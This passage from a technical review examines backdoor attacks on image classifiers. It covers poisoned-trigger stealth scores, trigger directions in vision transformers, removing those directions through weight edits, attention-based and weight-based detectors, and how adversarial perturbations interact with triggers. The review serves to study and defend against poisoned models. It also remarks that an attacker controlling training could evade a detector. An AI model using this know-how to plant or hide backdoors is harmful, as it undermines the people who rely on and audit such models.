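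- **Geometric warp:** Triggered images mixed with clean ones at first and separated later. They kept more information about the image than blended ones did.
- **Correctly labelled poison:** Triggered images started out scattered and gradually merged with the target class. At the end of training, they kept less information about the image than clean ones did.

Liu and colleagues attribute the BadNets result to the network encoding both the trigger and the original object. But the triggered images came from all ten classes, while each clean group came from one, and this extra variety would probably raise I(X; T) even without a trigger. Measuring I(X; T) on an equally varied set of clean images would show how much of the difference is due to the backdoor.

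The 10 per cent poisoning rate also left the target class with more triggered images than clean ones (5,000 and 4,500), because Liu and colleagues took a tenth of the images from every class. When they reduced the rate to 1 per cent, I(X; T) for the target class as a whole ended up almost the same as for other classes.

The "stealth score" combines the differences between the target class and the others, and a lower score means a less noticeable attack. On CIFAR-10 with a 10 per cent poisoning rate, BadNets had the lowest score, 0.28, although its trigger is easy to see. A trigger hidden in the image's frequencies had the highest, 0.55. The BadNets images still formed a distinct cluster, so an attack can be stealthy by this score but easy to find by clustering.

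### Reliability of the information estimates

Liu and colleagues estimated mutual information with InfoNCE, which trains a small auxiliary network to distinguish matching pairs, such as an image and its own activations, from mismatched ones. The better the network does this, the higher the estimate. They tested the method on cases where the true value was known. It gave 0.1929 nats for the mutual information between the presence of a trigger and the label, compared with a true value of 0.1936. It was also accurate for artificial data with five dimensions or fewer.

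These cases are much simpler than a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values and a layer of 512 units. The checks on the real network were less demanding. One theorem implies that a ten-class model with 80 per cent accuracy must have at least 1.33 nats of mutual information between images and predictions. The estimate was about 1.9, but many wrong estimates would also exceed that minimum. Standard InfoNCE also cannot return more than the logarithm of the number of pairs it compares. With the 512 mismatched pairs used for I(X; T), the limit is about 6.2 nats, so it would underestimate larger values.

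Halving the noise raised all the estimates but preserved the main differences between attacks, so comparisons within one setting are more trustworthy than the values themselves. Architecture had a larger effect than noise, and triggered BadNets images were harder to distinguish from clean ones by I(X; T) in VGG16 than in ResNet18. The published stealth scores are single values with no spread across replicates, so small gaps between attacks, such as 0.44 for the blended pattern and 0.40 for the warp, may be due to chance.

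## A trigger direction in vision transformers

When clean and triggered images form separate groups in a layer, some direction in the layer's activations separates them. The network may not use this direction to choose a label, so an experimenter can test it by changing the activations along the direction and checking whether the label changes. Researchers published such a test in March 2026, using vision transformers instead of convolutional networks.

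### Patches in a shared stream

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and converts the pixels of each patch into a vector, called a token. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 196 tokens. Many designs add a class token, which starts the same for every image and gathers information as it passes through the layers.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, copies information between tokens using several heads, each of which calculates how much every token should take from every other. The second is a small fully connected network that processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to the tokens instead of replacing them, so all the layers read from and write to one shared stream. The model then computes the class scores from the class token.

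DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, represents each token as 384 numbers, which correspond to the units discussed in earlier sections. A trigger in one corner of an image can affect the label only if some layer carries information about it from the patch tokens to the class token.

### A direction from two averages

To find the trigger direction at a given layer, the researchers compare activations from clean and triggered images:

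difference = average for triggered images − average for clean images

Dividing the difference by its length gives a direction r of length 1. Suppose a layer has two units, and its average activations are (3, 1) for clean images and (7, 4) for triggered images. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so r is (0.8, 0.6).

Adding (4, 3) to a clean image's activations imitates the trigger, and subtracting it from a triggered image's activations should cancel the trigger. An experimenter can also remove everything that lies along r:

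new activations = a − (a · r) r

The clean average has a component of 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3 along r, and the triggered average has a component of 8. Removing these components moves both averages to (0.6, −0.8). This eliminates the trigger's average effect, but also anything else the model represented along r, including the clean images' average component of 3.

The same removal is possible in the weights. Each layer has output weights W, which determine what it adds to the stream. Replacing them with

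W′ = W − r rᵀ W

stops the layer from writing along r, whatever image the model receives. For example, a layer that would have added (1, 2) now adds (−0.6, 0.8).

### Removing the direction from the weights

The models were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and most came from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models. The poisoning rates were 1, 5 and 10 per cent. Each dataset had up to seven attacks, including patches, blended patterns, geometric warps and a trigger that reduces the number of colour levels.

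Changing the activations along the direction strengthened or weakened the backdoor behaviour across datasets and attacks. Editing the weights usually reduced attack success to below 1 per cent. The following results show percentages before and after the edit for CIFAR-100 at a 5 per cent poisoning rate.

| Trigger | Attack success | Triggered images labelled correctly | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on target class |
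|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 78.7 → 0.0 | 18.7 → 80.7 | 81.5 → 81.8 | 91 → 70 |
| Optimized patch | 99.7 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 55.7 | 83.1 → 81.6 | 90 → 0 |
| Blended pattern | 99.5 → 53.9 | 0.5 → 22.8 | 82.5 → 81.9 | 92 → 81 |
| Geometric warp | 75.8 → 0.0 | 18.8 → 69.8 | 71.4 → 70.9 | 75 → 14 |
| Faint pattern, different for each image | 98.0 → 0.1 | 1.7 → 73.6 | 82.3 → 82.8 | 89 → 74 |
| Fewer colour levels | 98.2 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 64.0 | 71.9 → 71.7 | 73 → 38 |

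(The last column is the published recall, which apparently refers to the target class, because its values change in steps of one image in 100.)

The researchers emphasize that clean accuracy stays close to its original level. But accuracy on the target class drops much more, as it did in some of the pruning experiments. After the edit, the model with the optimized patch mislabelled every clean image of the target class.

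An attack success rate of zero is therefore weak evidence in that model, since a network that can no longer recognize the target class may rarely predict it, with or without the trigger. The second column is more informative. After the edit, the model classified over half of the triggered images correctly, so the edit did undo much of the trigger's effect. For the BadNets patch, the edited model classified triggered images almost as accurately as clean ones.

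The blended pattern shows that one direction doesn't always capture the whole backdoor. More than half of those attacks still succeeded after the edit.

### Patch triggers and distributed triggers

The researchers compared two ways of adding the direction. One changes only the class token, and the other changes every token, using a separate difference for each position. They tried both on several designs, including DeiT-S and Swin-S models trained on Tiny ImageNet. (Swin-S has no class token, so they used the average of all its tokens.)

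| | Changing all tokens works | Changing the class token works |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | From the earliest layers | Only in the last few layers |
| Geometric warp | From a few layers in | From about the middle layers |

The researchers attribute the differences in the right-hand column to how a model can detect each trigger. A warp slightly alters every image patch, so the model can detect it in each token separately and pass the result to the class token early. A patch trigger sits in a fixed place, so they think the model has to use position to detect it. The two other faint triggers, the image-specific pattern and the reduced colour levels, also reached the class token earlier than the patch triggers did.

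The results in the left-hand column probably have a simpler explanation than the early layers having already recognized a trigger. The first step of a vision transformer turns pixels into tokens by weighted sums, so the average difference for a fixed patch is roughly the patch itself, in the right position. Adding this difference to the tokens is much like pasting the trigger onto the image, and the later layers respond as usual. A warp changes different pixels in every image, so its differences largely cancel out in the average until some layer has computed a feature that warped images share.

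Attention heads also respond differently to patch and blended triggers. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attention the class token paid to each image patch. With a patch trigger, nearly all heads in a layer concentrated on the same spot. With a blended trigger, some heads spread their attention widely while others focused on a few patches. Both patterns tended to peak in the deeper layers. For patch triggers, this fits the late appearance of the trigger direction in the class token.

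Huang and colleagues used these two patterns to detect triggered images without knowing the trigger. Their detector flags an image if the heads agree too much, or differ too much in how concentrated their attention is. The thresholds are three standard deviations above the average for 128 clean images, which can come from an unrelated dataset. Across three patch attacks and one blended attack, the detector found between 90.8 and 100 per cent of triggered images and wrongly flagged between 0.17 and 5.94 per cent of clean ones.

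In the attack with the lowest detection rate, the attacker put the backdoor in the final classification step and left the earlier layers unchanged. Checking the attention pattern still detected 90.8 per cent of triggered images. The trigger's pixels must therefore have caused the pattern in that model, because the layers where it appeared contained no backdoor. An attention anomaly can thus reveal a suspicious image without establishing that the model is backdoored.

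### Adversarial examples and the trigger direction

If the trigger direction is an easy route to the target class, an algorithm that searches for any small change that causes an error might find it. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) reported this for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. Adversarial changes to clean images usually led a backdoored model to predict the target class, while a clean model's errors were spread almost evenly over the classes. The altered images also had features similar to those of triggered images.

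The March 2026 group repeated the test on vision transformers. They used projected gradient descent, which changes the pixels in small steps that increase the classification loss. No pixel value could change by more than 8 levels out of 255. They ran 5 steps on clean images and 15 on triggered ones, with 3,200 images in each test. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts for a 5 per cent poisoning rate.

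| Trigger | Clean to target, CIFAR-10 | Clean to target, CIFAR-100 | Triggered to original, CIFAR-10 | Triggered to original, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 14.8 | 5.5 | 68.9 | 32.0 |
| Optimized patch | 19.9 | 0.8 | 12.9 | 6.0 |
| Blended pattern | 18.3 | 0.2 | 63.9 | 22.2 |
| Geometric warp | 34.7 | 1.9 | 63.1 | 25.1 |
| Faint pattern, different for each image | 17.0 | 0.03 | 68.0 | 25.1 |
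| Fewer colour levels | 59.3 | 31.2 | 30.7 | 20.8 |

If errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, about 11 per cent of clean images would move to the target class on CIFAR-10 and about 1 per cent on CIFAR-100. All the CIFAR-10 results are above that level, though the BadNets patch is only slightly above it. On CIFAR-100, three of the six attacks are below it. The researchers conclude that the earlier finding applies mainly to datasets with few classes. One exception is the image-specific pattern on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It moved 69.5 per cent of clean images to the target class at a 10 per cent poisoning rate, compared with 3.8 per cent at a 5 per cent rate. This large difference is a reason not to generalize from a single model.

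An adversarial change can move an image to the target class without using the backdoor, so the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the change in the class token and the trigger direction. For the warp on CIFAR-100, at layer 6, the similarity averaged 0.68 for images that moved to the target class and −0.12 for the others. For the BadNets patch, the averages were 0.03 and 0.04, so the images that reached the target class did so without using the trigger direction at that depth. The limit on pixel changes probably explains the difference, because the algorithm can reproduce a faint warp within that limit but not a conspicuous patch.

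When the algorithm started from triggered images, the changes in the later layers pointed against the trigger direction for every attack. On CIFAR-100, the average cosine similarity at the last listed layer was between −0.68 and −0.91 for images that returned to their original class, and mostly similar for images that moved to another class. The algorithm apparently has to undo the trigger's effect before the label can change, which would explain an earlier finding that triggered images need more steps than clean ones.

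The optimized patch was unusually resistant. The researchers report that 45.9 per cent of its images returned to their original class on CIFAR-100, but the count, 192 of 3,200, is 6 per cent. Both figures are right if the first covers only images whose label changed. In that case, about 2,800 images kept the target label through all 15 steps, and their activations would explain why the average similarity for images that did not return was only −0.18 for this trigger.

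### Detecting a backdoor from the weights

Faint triggers appear early in the class token, which suggested a way to detect them without any images. Each class has a readout direction, set by the final layer's weights for that class. A clean model is unlikely to write strongly along one class's readout direction in its first layers, but a model backdoored with a faint trigger may.

For each class, the researchers multiply the readout direction by the output weights of the first few layers and give the class a score based on the products that exceed a threshold. They then calculate

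Z = (highest score − second-highest score) / spread of the other scores

and treat the top class as a backdoor target if Z is above 3. (If the spread is very small, they divide by the threshold instead.)

The method takes about a minute per model. It easily found the warp and the reduced colour levels, gave borderline results for the image-specific pattern, and failed on patch triggers. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds on models they knew to be backdoored, so these results do not give a false-alarm rate. They expect an attacker who controls training could evade the method fairly easily.

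### What an intervention adds

Even a clean traffic-sign model would have a direction for a yellow square, so finding a trigger direction is no evidence of a backdoor. Showing that the label depends on that direction is much better evidence, because removing a correlated feature that the model doesn't use would not restore the true labels.

Intervening on the trigger direction reveals more about the backdoor in the middle layers than near the output. Near the output, triggered images already have high scores for the target class, so the trigger direction is partly that class's readout direction, and adding it would produce the target label in a clean model too. The usual controls, random directions and a clean model, would help measure how much of a middle-layer effect is specific to the backdoor.

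The direction also depends on which images are compared. Triggered images differ from clean ones both in containing the trigger and in receiving the target label. Comparing them with clean images of the target class would hold the label constant, though the objects in the images would differ. For language models, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one direction from comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, and another from comparing refused and answered harmless requests. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.10, although both might seem to represent refusal.

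All of these measurements except the weight-based detector require the trigger, which the researchers name as their main limitation. A defender with a suspect model would first have to reconstruct the trigger, and even that may not be enough. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports that other patterns can still activate a backdoor after a defence has suppressed the original trigger.

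### Searching one unit at a time

A direction can be obvious when no single unit is. Suppose a trigger moves the class token of DeiT-S by 5 along a direction that weights all 384 units equally, and that clean images have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Each unit then moves by only

5 / √384 = 0.26

standard deviations. A search for units with two peaks in their output would find nothing, although clean and triggered images hardly overlap along the direction. If the target class's score depends on this direction, silencing one unit removes about 0.26 per cent of the trigger's effect on it.

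Pruning single units has disabled many backdoors in convolutional networks, so those backdoors must have depended heavily on relatively few units. Finding a trigger direction in a vision transformer does not prove that its backdoor is more widely spread, because a direction can lie almost entirely along one unit. An experimenter could test this by removing units in order of their weight in r, largest first. If removing a handful restored the true labels, a search of single units could succeed, but if it took hundreds, the defender would have to look for the direction itself.
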